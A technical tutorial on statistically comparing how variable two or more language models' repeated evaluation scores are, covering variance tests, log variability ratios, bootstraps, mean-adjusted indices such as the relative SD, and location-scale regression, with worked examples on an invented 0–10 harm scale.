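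The bottom row comes from a statistical model with a single within-prompt variance for all 12 language models, so it can't show whether one language model's scores vary more than another's. To compare them, the evaluator needs a separate variance for each, either calculated directly or estimated along with the means.

Even then, originality would be a tricky score to compare. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14 ideas per answer and GPT 5.1 gave more than 150. If the ideas are independent, an average over 150 has about a third of the SD of an average over 14, so GPT 5.1's scores could vary less just because its lists are longer.

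*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a similar case. Variation between runs was much lower on MindEval, where each answer is a whole ten-turn therapy session, than on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The paper's explanation is that random differences average out over the turns. On MT-Bench, variation between runs also fell as models became more capable, which the paper attributes to stronger models being more deterministic. But stronger models also tend to score closer to the top of the scale, where scores have less room to vary, and the raw variances can't separate these two explanations.

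### Testing for a difference on one prompt

The F test is the oldest test of whether two models' repeated scores on one prompt differ in variance. It divides one sample variance by the other. For models B and A, the ratio is 4.00/1.44, or 2.78. If the scores are normal (bell-shaped) and the true variances are equal, the ratio follows a known distribution that depends only on the numbers of runs. With 200 runs each, a ratio of 2.78 would almost never occur by chance.

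The test assumes that scores are normally distributed and is very sensitive to violations of that assumption, as Gurvich and Naumova explain in *Subgroup Inconsistency and the Dilution Effect in Levene's Test for Homoscedasticity* (2026). The kurtosis matters most. It is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for normal scores and is higher when a few scores lie far from the rest. Those few scores then account for most of the variance, so the sample variance depends heavily on how many of them are in the sample.

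*The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory and Practice* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2009) describes a correction for Bartlett's test, which extends the F test to several groups. The correction multiplies the test statistic by 2/(kurtosis − 1). For normal scores, this factor is 1. For exponentially distributed scores, which have a kurtosis of 9, it is 1/4, so the uncorrected statistic would be four times too large. Harm scores that are mostly 0 with an occasional 8 can easily have a kurtosis like that.

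Howard Levene's 1960 test compares the spread of models' scores by comparing averages. It replaces each score with its distance from that model's mean, ignoring the sign, then uses an ordinary analysis of variance to test whether the average distance differs between models. Analysis of variance tolerates non-normal data fairly well. In 1974 Brown and Forsythe proposed measuring distances from the median, which works better for skewed scores and is now the usual version.

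The Brown–Forsythe test is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that on another prompt each model has only five runs.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Median | 2 | 5 |
| Distances from the median | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 |
| Average distance | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The average of all ten distances is 1.6, and each model's average differs from it by 0.8. The sum of squares between the models is therefore 5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.8² = 6.4. It has 1 degree of freedom, one fewer than the number of models.

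The squared differences between each model's distances and their average add up to 2.8 for A and 11.2 for B, or 14.0 in total. Ten distances minus two averages leaves 8 degrees of freedom, so the mean square within models is 14.0/8 = 1.75. The test statistic is F = 6.4/1.75, or about 3.66 on 1 and 8 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.09. If the two models were equally variable, a result at least this extreme would occur about 9% of the time.

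The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09), although B's SD (3.16) is more than two and a half times A's (1.22). This is partly because of how the test works. With an odd number of runs, one score is always the median, so one distance per model has to be 0. Gastwirth and colleagues report that this makes the test too conservative when groups have ten scores or fewer. One remedy they describe is to drop that zero from each group, which here gives F = 8 on 1 and 6 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. The evaluator needs more runs when the choice between two reasonable procedures moves p from 0.09 to 0.03.

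The Brown–Forsythe test has two weaknesses that matter for safety scores. First, it compares average distances from the median, which can be the same for two models with very different SDs. Suppose one model scores 4 in half of its runs and 6 in the other half, while another scores 0 in 90% of its runs and 10 in the rest. Both have an average distance of 1, but the first has an SD of 1 and the second an SD of 3. The test would tend to find no difference, even though only the second model ever gives a maximally harmful answer.

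Second, if a model scores 0 in more than half of its runs, its median is 0 and each score's distance from the median is the score itself. When this is true of both models, the Brown–Forsythe test compares their mean scores. An evaluator who reports a significant result as a difference in variability would then actually be reporting a difference in average harm.

A single test of more than two models can miss a pair that differs, but picking out a pair to test can produce a false positive. Gurvich and Naumova give an example with three groups of 15 scores, all drawn from the same distribution. Levene's test gives a false positive for two of the groups (p = 0.03) but finds no significant difference among all three (p = 0.10). An evaluator who planned to compare two particular models should test that pair directly. One who picks the most different pair after seeing the scores has to correct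 for the number of pairs searched.

### Measuring the size of the difference

A p-value doesn't say how much more variable one model is. For that, the evaluator can use the log variability ratio, lnVR, which is the natural logarithm of one SD divided by the other. It is 0 when the SDs are equal, and swapping the models only changes its sign. (A related index, lnCVR, divides each SD by its mean first.)

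*Differences in Variability*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, gives the standard error for independent groups:

SE = √[ n_A / (2(n_A − 1)²) + n_B / (2(n_B − 1)²) ].

It also adds a small correction, which is zero when both models have the same number of runs. For the two invented models, lnVR is ln(2.0/1.2) = 0.51 and the standard error is 0.071. The 95% interval is 0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or about 0.37 to 0.65. Undoing the logarithm shows that B's SD is 1.67 times A's, with an interval from 1.45 to 1.92.

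The chapter gives a second formula for paired data, where the same people appear in both groups. That formula does not suit repeated runs of one prompt, because A's seventeenth run has no connection to B's.

Like the F test, the standard error of lnVR assumes normally distributed scores, and A's scores can't be normal. Their mean is 1.0 and their SD is 1.2, so a normal curve would put about a fifth of them below 0. If both models' scores followed beta distributions with the stated means and SDs, the kurtosis would be about 6.7 for A and 2.7 for B. The interval for lnVR would then be roughly 0.32 to 0.70, over a third wider than the normal formula gives. B would still be clearly more variable, but if the difference were smaller, the wider interval might include 0.

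The evaluator rarely knows the distribution's true shape, and a bootstrap avoids having to assume one. The evaluator draws 200 scores at random from A's 200, putting each one back before the next draw, does the same for B, and computes lnVR from the drawn scores. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the scores are skewed, the interval widens by as much as their shape warrants.

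A bootstrap can only reuse scores that the evaluator has collected. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 500 runs, a sample of 200 runs will miss it about two times out of three, and resampling those 200 scores cannot produce it.

### How many runs to collect

Detecting a difference in spread takes many runs. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that one model's SD is 20% larger than the other's, testing at the 5% level. The estimated lnVR is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true lnVR must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Since ln(1.2) is 0.182, the standard error can be at most 0.182/2.80, or 0.065. With n runs per model, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 1), so each model needs about 237 runs.

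That figure is for independent, normal scores. If the scores have a kurtosis of 9, the variance of lnVR is four times as large, so the evaluator needs about four times as many runs.

| True difference in SD | Runs per model, normal scores | Runs per model, kurtosis of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,460 |
| 20% | 237 | 945 |
| 50% | 49 | 190 |

Most evaluations use far fewer runs per prompt than this, so a non-significant test is very weak evidence that two models are equally variable. In the worked example from *Differences in Variability*, each group has 50 scores and one group's SD is 29% larger than the other's. The interval for lnVR runs from −0.03 to 0.53, which is compatible with both no difference and an SD 70% larger.

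Santos, Oivo and Juristo (2018) make the same point in *Moving Beyond the Mean* with a simulated software experiment. They drew 15 scores from each of two distributions with the same mean and with SDs of 0.09 and 0.20. The Brown–Forsythe test gave p = 0.147. They attribute this non-significant result to the small sample, but chance also contributed, because the sample SDs were 0.115 and 0.173, much closer together than the true ones. With normal scores, an F test would detect a difference as large as the true one in roughly five out of six such experiments, but someone who runs only one experiment can't tell whether it is one that missed a real difference.

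### Many prompts

Most tests have many prompts with a few runs of each. Pooling all of a model's scores into one SD mixes variation between runs with variation between prompts. Suppose one model scores 2 and 2 on an easy prompt and 8 and 8 on a hard one, while another scores 4 and 6 on both. The pooled SDs are 3.5 and 1.2, so the first model looks far more variable, even though its scores didn't change between runs and the second model's differed by 2 points on each prompt.

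The NHS study includes a test that seems to have this problem. Normand and colleagues added a line to each patient's record stating their ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and ran each version three times. The SDs of the scores were 0.309, 0.300 and 0.309, and Levene's test found no significant difference (p = 0.498). These SDs are apparently pooled over patients, since repeated runs on one patient had an SD of only 0.192. Differences between patients could account for as much as 60% of the variance. If one of the added lines had increased the variance between runs by half, the pooled SD would have risen only from about 0.31 to 0.34. The result is some evidence that the overall distribution of scores was similar across versions, but the test could have missed a moderate change in consistency between runs.

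The solution is to centre the scores within each prompt by subtracting each model's average on that prompt from its scores there. The remaining variation is between runs, and its variance on each prompt is the within-prompt variance. Averaging these variances over the prompts gives one figure per model. The lnVR is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' figures.

Estimating each prompt's average score uses up one degree of freedom. Fifty prompts with five runs each therefore give 250 scores but only 200 degrees of freedom, and two runs per prompt give only half as many degrees of freedom as scores. Sixty prompts with five runs each would be about enough to detect a 20% difference in SD if the scores were normally distributed and each model's spread was the same on every prompt.

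In practice the spread differs a great deal between prompts, and scores from the same prompt are related. An ordinary Brown–Forsythe test on the centred scores would treat them as independent and usually overstate the evidence. A bootstrap should instead resample whole prompts. With 50 prompts, the evaluator draws 50 at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of both models on each one, and recalculates lnVR. The runs don't need resampling too, because each prompt's variance already includes the sampling error from its runs.

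Zhang resampled whole requests in this way. Haase and colleagues resampled runs within each combination of model and prompt, which keeps the ten prompts fixed. Their 95% interval for the prompt share of originality, 35.8% to 37.1%, is therefore very narrow, and it applies only to those ten phrasings. Ten would be a small sample for generalising to other phrasings. Even with normally distributed prompt effects, the true variance between prompts could be anywhere from about half the estimate to more than three times as large.

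A few prompts with erratic scores can also dominate the average variance. If a model has a within-prompt variance of 0.1 on 49 prompts and 20 on the fiftieth, that one prompt supplies 80% of the total. The evaluator could instead calculate lnVR for each prompt and average the results, which gives every prompt equal weight. But lnVR is undefined for a prompt if either model scored the same in every run, which happens often with coarse scores and few runs. Dropping those prompts would remove the cases where a model was most consistent.

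## Dividing out the mean with an index

The simplest adjustment for the mean divides each model's spread by the spread expected at that mean. If the result is the same for two models, their different means are enough to explain their different spreads. Several indices work this way, but they make different assumptions about how the expected spread depends on the mean, so the choice of index can determine which of two models looks more variable.

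On the 0–10 harm scale, the invented model A has a mean of 1.0 and an SD of 1.2, and B has a mean of 3.0 and an SD of 2.0. Before any adjustment, B's SD is 67% larger than A's.

### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the SD divided by the mean. *Meta-analysis of variation* (Nakagawa, Poulin and colleagues, 2015) proposed comparing two groups by lnCVR, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first group's CV to the second's. An lnCVR of 0.05 means that the first group's CV is about 5% larger.

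They say it should be used only if a score of zero means a complete absence of whatever the scale measures and the SD is proportional to the mean. Body size in animals comes close to meeting both conditions. In their data, the CV of body size was about 4% higher in male mammals than in females, and about 6% higher in female birds than in males. When they estimated how the SD depends on the mean from the data, instead of assuming proportionality, the differences were still about 4% and 5%.

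The cost of running a model also meets the conditions fairly well, since Smékal found that the SD of costs grew almost in proportion to their mean. Counts of independent rare errors don't meet them, because their SD grows only with the square root of the mean. A model that averages 4 errors per task has a CV of about 0.50, and one that averages 16 has a CV of about 0.25, so the second looks half as variable even though both models' errors are equally random.

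The CV works worst on a scale with a ceiling. As the mean approaches the ceiling, the SD has to shrink, and dividing it by a larger mean shrinks the CV further. On a 0–10 scale, the CV can be as high as 3.0 at a mean of 1, but no higher than 0.33 at a mean of 9. In *Against coefficient of variation for estimation of intraindividual variability with accuracy measures*, Golay, Fagot and Lecerf (2013) listed every possible result for a test of 10 items scored from 0 to 5 and found that the CV and the mean shared about 57% of their variance. They concluded that the CV will almost always make people with low scores look more variable.

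### Reversing the scale

A's CV is 1.2/1.0, or 1.20, and B's is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. By this index B is 44% less variable than A, even though its raw SD is larger.

If the developer instead reports safety, defined as 10 minus harm, the SDs are still 1.2 and 2.0, because the answers, the judge and the distances between scores haven't changed. But the means are now 9.0 and 7.0, so the CVs are 0.13 and 0.29, and by this measure B is now more than twice as variable as A.

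Collecting more runs would not settle the matter. Senior, Viechtbauer and Nakagawa (2020), in *Revisiting and expanding the meta-analysis of variation*, discuss this standard error for lnCVR when the two groups are independent:

SE = √[ SD_A² / (n_A × mean_A²) + 1 / (2(n_A − 1)) + SD_B² / (n_B × mean_B²) + 1 / (2(n_B − 1)) ].

With 200 runs each, the 95% interval for the ratio of B's CV to A's is 0.44 to 0.70 on the harm scale and 1.85 to 2.48 on the safety scale. Both results are highly significant, but they contradict each other. More runs would narrow both intervals without resolving the contradiction.

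Moving the zero point also changes the CV. If the judge used a scale from 1 to 11 instead, the CVs would be 0.60 and 0.50. The CV therefore requires a quantity that has a non-arbitrary zero and no upper limit, such as cost or time.

(For anyone calculating lnCVR on such data, *Differences in Variability* shows how to do it with the metafor package for the R programming language. The chapter's printed formula for the small-sample correction has a sign error, however. It adds two terms that should have opposite signs, so swapping the groups would not simply reverse the sign of the result. Senior and colleagues give the correct version.)

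### Variation independent of the mean

The CV divides by the mean itself. A more flexible index divides by a power of the mean, which the researcher estimates from the data. It has the name variation independent of the mean, or VIM:

VIM = 100 × SD / mean^β.

VIM is the CV as a percentage when β = 1 and the SD multiplied by 100 when β = 0. The idea is based partly on Taylor's law, a pattern in many biological and physical systems in which the variance is proportional to a power of the mean. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the SD against the mean is then a straight line with slope β.

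Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Visit‑to‑visit variability of inflammation–immunity indices and prognosis in hepatocellular carcinoma*, calculated VIM for 528 liver cancer patients. Each patient had at least three blood tests in the first 90 days of treatment, which gave a mean and an SD for an index of inflammation. Across the patients β was 0.94, so VIM was nearly the same as the CV.

To estimate β, an evaluator would need means and SDs from many prompts or many models. With only two models, the fitted line passes exactly through both points, so the models have the same VIM whatever their scores. For A and B, β would be ln(2.0/1.2)/ln(3.0/1.0), or 0.465, and both would have a VIM of 120.

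Even then, no single power fits the whole range of a bounded scale, because the SD rises towards the middle and falls after it. β will be positive if most prompts have low means and negative if most have high means. Reversing the scale changes the result here too.

Despite its name, VIM may also still depend on the mean. When Du and colleagues sorted their patients into four equal groups by VIM, the median of the patients' average inflammation rose from 250 in the lowest group to 980 in the highest. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because fitting β makes the logarithm of VIM uncorrelated with the logarithm of the mean in the patients used for the fit. Du and colleagues also adjusted for average inflammation when they related VIM to survival. Whatever explains the pattern, it is a good reason to plot any adjusted index against the mean before relying on it.

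### The relative SD

On a scale with two ends, the mean and the number of scores determine the largest possible SD. Mestdagh and colleagues divide the observed SD by that maximum. The result, the relative SD, runs from 0 when all scores are equal to 1 when they are as spread out as the mean permits. (For pass/fail scores it is always 1, so it can't distinguish between models.)

The relative SD is 1.2/3.0, or 0.40, for A and 2.0/4.58, or 0.44, for B. B's relative SD is 9% larger than A's, while its raw SD is 67% larger. Reversing the scale swaps the mean's distance from the floor with its distance from the ceiling. The maximum SD depends on the product of these distances, so both it and the relative SD stay the same.

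Mestdagh and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their mood from 0 to 100. One alternates between 0 and 1, the other between 50 and 51. Their SDs are the same, but over a long series their relative SDs are about 0.07 and 0.01. Mestdagh and colleagues think this is right, because people intuitively perceive the step from 0 to 1 as larger. Whether this is also right for harm scores depends on the scoring instructions. If a score of 1 means a mildly worded refusal and a score of 0 a firm one, the difference between them may hardly matter.

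With few runs, the relative SD should use the exact maximum variance for that number of scores. The five scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 have a variance of 1.5 and an exact maximum of 5, so their relative SD is √(1.5/5), or 0.55. Using the large-sample maximum of 9 would give 0.41. Mestdagh and colleagues provide R and MATLAB software for the exact calculation. Because the exact maximum changes with the number of runs, an evaluator with small samples should run both models the same number of times.

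### The normalised variance

Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, arrived at nearly the same index from ecology. Their normalised variance, δ, is the variance divided by the largest variance possible at that mean in a large sample:

δ = variance / [(mean − L)(U − mean)].

For large samples it is the square of the relative SD. A's δ is 1.44/9, or 0.16, and B's is 4/21, or 0.19.

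They justify the formula with the beta distribution, whose variance is the largest possible variance divided by 1 + v, where v measures how tightly the scores cluster. Dividing by the largest possible variance therefore leaves

δ = 1/(1 + v).

If the scores follow beta distributions, δ measures only how tightly they cluster, because v can stay the same while the mean changes. A has a v of 5.25 and B has a v of 4.25, so B's scores cluster slightly less tightly.

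| Index | A | B | B divided by A | B divided by A, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| CV | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Relative SD | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| δ | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The last two rows show the same difference as a ratio of SDs (1.09) and as a ratio of variances (1.19). An evaluator who reports the difference as a percentage should say whether it refers to the SD or the variance.

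Pellett and Valbuena also checked δ on satellite maps of crop cover, which runs from 0% to 100%. They took 39,690 small patches of land, chosen so that their average cover was spread evenly across the range, and calculated the spread among the 400 pixels in each. δ depended on the mean less than a third as strongly as the SD, the variance or the CV did. Some dependence remained, as expected for data that only roughly follow a beta distribution.

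If a quantity has a floor L but no ceiling, their formula becomes the variance divided by (mean − L). This version assumes that the variance is proportional to the mean, whereas the CV assumes that the SD is, so at most one of them can be right for the same data.

| Invented example | Means | SDs | CVs | Variance divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 4 and 16 | 2 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 |
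| Cost in dollars | 1 and 4 | 0.30 and 1.20 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.09 and 0.36 |

Pellett and Valbuena present δ as independent of the mean for all quantities with a floor but no ceiling, but their proof covers only gamma distributions (a family of skewed curves that start at zero) with a constant scale parameter. Costs like Smékal's behave differently, and the CV is the better choice for them.

### An interval for the adjusted ratio

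The ratio of 1.09 comes from 200 runs per model, so it needs a margin of uncertainty. Senior and colleagues give standard errors for normally distributed scores, whose sample means and SDs are uncorrelated. Harm scores crowded near the floor are skewed, and a sample with a few extra high scores will have both a higher mean and a higher SD.

The bootstrap used for the raw ratio accounts for this as long as it repeats the adjustment for every resample. Each time, the evaluator resamples A's and B's scores, uses the new means to recalculate the largest possible SDs, divides each model's new SD by its largest possible SD to get its relative SD, and records the logarithm of the ratio of B's relative SD to A's. The evaluator then computes the interval from these values as before.

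Keeping the original maximums of 3.0 and 4.58 throughout would be a mistake, because it would treat the means as known exactly and ignore that the mean and the SD tend to rise together.

If A's and B's scores followed beta distributions, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.26, so B's relative SD could plausibly be anywhere from 6% smaller than A's to 26% larger. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is somewhat narrower than the one for the raw ratio under the same assumption, because when a resample contains more high scores, the SD and the maximum both increase, and the division cancels part of the change.

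### How well the relative SD performs

Mestdagh and colleagues tested the relative SD in simulations where they knew the right answer. Each data set had 50 people with 50 ratings each on a scale from 0 to 100, plus an outcome, such as depression, that depended on each person's mean and variability. They checked how often a regression that included the mean detected the effect of variability.

| Measure that affected the outcome | Range of people's means | Detected using the SD | Detected using the relative SD |
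|---|---|---|---|
| Relative SD | 25 to 75 | 88% | 89% |
| Relative SD | 25 to 100 | 55% | 77% |
| SD | 40 to 60 | 82% | 81% |
| SD | 25 to 100 | 34% | 20% |

The choice of index hardly mattered when the means were far from the ends of the scale. Near the ends, the better index was whichever one the researchers had used to create the outcome, so evaluators can't use the simulations to choose an index for a language model's scores. The simulations do show that leaving out the mean can produce many false positives. In one set-up where variability had no effect, a regression on the SD alone found an effect in 76% of data sets, while both analyses in the table gave false positives at close to the intended 5%.

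They also examined three large collections of real ratings. On a dating site, 135,359 people each rated at least 20 others from 1 to 10, and the correlation between a person's mean and SD was −0.52, compared with −0.25 between the mean and the relative SD. Using the relative SD also shrank the correlation from −0.56 to −0.22 for 2,019 films rated from 1 to 5 stars, and from 0.66 to 0.08 for the number of positive emotions that 1,566 people reported through a phone app. The remaining correlations may come from behaviour. For instance, people who find most others unattractive may really differ in how selective they are. The index may also not have removed all the correlation that the scale creates.

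The choice of index mattered in both smaller studies. In one, 34 patients with borderline personality disorder and 30 healthy people rated their emotions ten times a day for eight days. The patients' negative emotions had clearly larger SDs (p = 0.0001). Adding the mean to the regression raised the p-value to 0.057, and also replacing the SD with the relative SD raised it to 0.194. For feelings of depression alone, the three p-values were 0.0001, 0.046 and 0.727.

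Mestdagh and colleagues write that this leaves no more room for discussion, which is too strong a claim for a sample of 64 people. For negative emotions as a whole, their estimate implies that a relative SD higher by 0.1 multiplies the odds of having the disorder by 1.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 4.4. The data are therefore consistent with both no extra variability and a good deal of it.

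The other study found the opposite. Ninety-five people rated their self-esteem ten times a day for a week. With the mean included, the SD of those ratings did not significantly predict symptoms of depression (p = 0.160), but the relative SD did (p = 0.014). Using the relative SD can therefore either weaken a finding or uncover one that was not significant with the raw SD.

### Varied habitats and bird species

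Pellett and Valbuena applied their index to a dispute about whether more varied habitats support more species, as classical theory predicts. An earlier analysis of breeding birds in Catalonia had found that the number of species first rose and then fell as the range of elevations in an area increased. Ecologists explained this pattern by a trade-off, in which more kinds of habitat leave less room for each.

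But the number of species also depends on average elevation, and is highest at middling heights. Land near sea level also has little room to vary in height. Pellett and Valbuena showed by calculation that these two facts can produce a hump even if more variety always increases the number of species. They then reanalysed 285 squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. The hump appeared when they measured variety by the range of elevations and allowed only a straight-line effect of average elevation. When they used δ instead of the range, they found no significant hump, and squares with more variety had more species.

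It is less clear how much of this was due to δ. The hump also disappeared when they kept the range but modeled the effect of average elevation as a curve, so a better model of the mean would have removed it without a new index. With the curve included, the range and δ explained almost the same share of the differences in species numbers (31.9% and 32.7%). The analysis also used the floor-only version of δ, because elevation has no fixed ceiling, so it provides little evidence about the two-ended version needed for harm scores.

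### Scores near the ends of the scale

Dividing by a very small maximum magnifies noise. Suppose a third model always gives harmless answers, but the judge mistakenly gives 10 of its 200 runs a 1 instead of a 0. The mean is 0.05 and the SD is only 0.22, but the relative SD is 0.31, not far below A's 0.40.

An almost perfectly consistent model that made a single mistake in 200 runs would have a relative SD of 1, the highest possible value. Its scores add up to 1, and no other 200 scores on the scale with that total are more spread out than a single 1 and 199 zeros. Its δ would be only 0.10, because δ uses the large-sample maximum. Mestdagh and colleagues advise against the relative SD when a researcher has good reason to believe that the small spread near an end of the scale is real.

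Otherwise, they remedy this by weighting each case by the square of its largest possible SD, which gives such cases less weight. On the harm scale, a prompt with a mean of 5 has a weight of 25 and one with a mean of 0.1 has a weight of 0.99, so the second counts for about 4% as much. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten prompts, five of each kind, would have an effective sample size of about 5.4. In the simulations, weighted analyses that ignored this reduction gave false positives more than 10% of the time.

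For a test with many prompts, the evaluator adds up each model's within-prompt variances and divides the total by the sum of the largest possible variances. The result is the average of the prompts' δ values, using the same weights. With only a few runs per prompt, random error in the means makes the largest possible variances come out slightly too small. To correct this, the evaluator divides each prompt's variance by its number of runs and adds the result to that prompt's largest possible variance. To get an interval, the evaluator resamples whole prompts and repeats the calculation.

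A prompt on which every run scores 0 has no index, since its variance and its maximum possible variance are both zero. In the weighted calculation, it adds nothing to either total. This is unavoidable, because one can't tell from such scores whether the model is consistent or the scale is too coarse. But it can mean that two models' indexes are based on different sets of prompts. If A always scores 0 on 40 of 50 prompts and B on none, A's index describes 10 prompts and B's describes 50. The evaluator should report how many prompts each index describes, and check whether the result holds on the prompts that count for both models. Golay and colleagues recommend choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, so that few averages fall near either end of the scale.

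The index also depends on the limits chosen for the scale. Pellett and Valbuena warn against using the lowest and highest scores in a small sample as the limits, and Mestdagh and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate differences in how people use a scale from differences in their variability. If the judge never gave more than 8, the ratio of B's relative SD to A's would rise only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.14, but a judge that used different parts of the scale for the two models could distort the comparison more.

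### When the scores do not follow a beta distribution

The relative SD and δ remove the mean's influence completely only for certain distributions, the most useful of which is the beta. Another common choice for bounded scores is the logit-normal distribution, which assumes that the transformed scores ln[(x − L)/(U − x)] are normally distributed. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale out to infinity, so the SD of the transformed scores, called the latent SD, can take any positive value whatever their mean is.

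In Mestdagh and colleagues' simulations of such scores, the relative SD undercorrected, so it still depended somewhat on the mean, especially when the latent SD was small. Its correlation with the latent SD was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary SD.

The difference changes whether A or B counts as more variable. If their scores followed logit-normal distributions with the same means and SDs, the latent SDs would be about 1.35 for A and 1.13 for B, so B would be about 16% less variable than A. By relative SD, B is 9% more variable. The evaluator can check which curve fits the actual scores better, but 200 runs may not be enough to tell, particularly if many of A's scores are exactly 0.

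The latent SD's formula is undefined for a score at either end of the scale, so the researcher has to treat each score as a small interval. The latent SD also stretches differences near the ends even more than the relative SD does. In the self-esteem study, it produced three extreme outliers among the 95 people. The correlation between the latent mean and the latent SD was 0.77 with the outliers included and −0.03 without them.

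## Modelling the mean and the spread together

The relative SD and δ each assume a particular relationship between the mean and the spread. An evaluator with scores on many prompts can instead estimate that relationship from the scores and check whether two models' spreads still differ at the same mean. Evaluators usually do this with a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others and estimates how much each contributes.

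### Regressing the SD on the mean

A common shortcut is to calculate a mean and an SD for each model on each prompt, then fit a regression that predicts the SD from the mean and from which model gave the answers. The coefficient for the model should then show how much its SD differs from the other model's at the same mean.

*Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs* (Hao, 2026) used a version of this shortcut. Four models replied 100 times each to 61 chat messages, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. For each set of 100 replies, Hao measured how similar every pair was in meaning and calculated the SD of those similarities. In a regression on the 488 SDs, GPT-5.4 nano's were 0.037 lower than GPT-4o mini's when the models saw no earlier conversation, against a baseline of 0.122.

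The regression did not include the mean similarity, which Hao modelled separately. The two models' means differed by only 0.005, so the mean probably explains little of this gap. Temperature might explain more, because Hao set it to 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and could not set it for the other three. The SD of pairwise similarities is also an odd measure of variability, because a model whose replies were all equally different from one another would have an SD of 0.

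The first problem with adding the mean to the regression is that a straight line can't fit a curved relationship. Suppose one model has means of 1 and 9 on two prompts, another has means of 4 and 6, and both models' scores follow beta distributions with v = 5. The first model's SD is 1.2 on both prompts, and the second's is 2.0 on both. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so the regression attributes the whole gap of 0.8 to the model, even though the same curve relates SD to mean for both models.

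A second problem is that some SDs are zero. Researchers often use the logarithm of the SD, because differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, but zero has no logarithm. If a model scores 0 in 80% of its runs and each prompt is run five times, about a third of the prompts will score 0 every time and have an SD of zero. Dropping these prompts distorts the comparison, just as it does with lnVR. Adding a small constant to every SD keeps them, but changing that constant from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the logarithm for a zero SD from −2.3 to −4.6, which affects about a third of the data.

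The third problem is that the mean and the SD are estimated from the same few runs, so their errors are correlated. Suppose a model scores 8 in 5% of its runs and 0 in the rest, on every prompt. With five runs per prompt, about 77% of prompts will have a mean and an SD of 0, and about 20% will have one 8, which gives a mean of 1.6 and an SD of 3.6. A regression would show a steep relationship between the mean and the SD, even though every prompt has the same true mean and SD.

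When scores are symmetrical, random error in the means flattens the estimated slope, so the regression removes too little of the mean's influence on the spread and attributes the rest to the AI model.

An alternative is to fit the mean first and then analyse the leftover errors. Dumitrascu, Darnell and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian test to identify variance effects*, compared a two-step test of this kind with one that estimates the mean and the variance together. They were looking for genes that change how variable a trait is. On simulated data, they scored each test from 0 to 1 on how well it separated real effects from null ones, and the two-step test scored up to 0.12 lower than the joint one. (They drew these data from the equations that the joint test assumes, which gave it an advantage.)

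Estimating the mean and the spread together is not enough if the equation for the spread leaves out the mean. Dumitrascu and colleagues point out that when the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed, the variance depends on the mean, so groups with different means will also have different variances.

### The location-scale model

A location-scale model has one equation for the mean (the location) and another for the spread (the scale), and the software estimates both at once from the individual scores. Because the model doesn't need a separate SD for each prompt, it avoids the problem of zeros. It also accounts for uncertainty in the means.

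For two models, let "model" be 0 for A and 1 for B. All logarithms are natural. The equations are:

score = mean + SD × error

log[(mean − L)/(U − mean)] = β0 + β1·model + prompt effect + model × prompt effect

log SD = γ0 + γ1·model + γ2·½log[(mean − L)(U − mean)] + prompt effect on the spread

In the basic version, the error in the first equation follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The second equation uses a logarithm to keep the mean between the floor and the ceiling. Without the logarithm, the regression could predict a harm score below 0, which would make the third equation undefined.

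The prompt effects are random effects, meaning that the regression treats them as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its standard deviation. The estimates for a prompt with only five runs therefore also use data from the other prompts. The prompt effect in the second equation lets some prompts produce more harmful answers from both models, and the model × prompt effect lets a prompt be unusually hard for only one of them. The prompt effect in the third equation lets some prompts make both models more erratic.

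*Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed‐Effect Location‐Scale Models* describes a version of the location-scale model that also has an equation for the variance between subjects. If the prompts are treated as subjects, this version could show whether one AI model's average score varies more from prompt to prompt than another's.

The test is whether γ1 differs from zero. exp(γ1) is the ratio of B's SD to A's at the same mean, and γ2 determines how strongly the regression adjusts for the mean.

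- If γ2 = 0, the mean drops out of the third equation, and γ1 is the raw log variability ratio.
- If γ2 = 1, the SD is proportional to the largest SD possible at that mean, and γ1 is the log ratio of the relative SDs.

For the two invented models, the largest possible SDs are 3.0 and 4.58, so γ1 = 0.51 − 0.42 × γ2.

| γ2 | γ1 | B's SD divided by A's at the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
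| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 1.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.12 | 0.88 |

### Why the models' means must overlap

Scores on one prompt can't show which row of the table is right. One prompt gives only two SDs, one per model, but the third equation has three unknowns, γ0, γ1 and γ2. For any value of γ2, some pair of values for γ0 and γ1 reproduces both SDs exactly. More runs would make the SD estimates more precise, but every row would still fit them.

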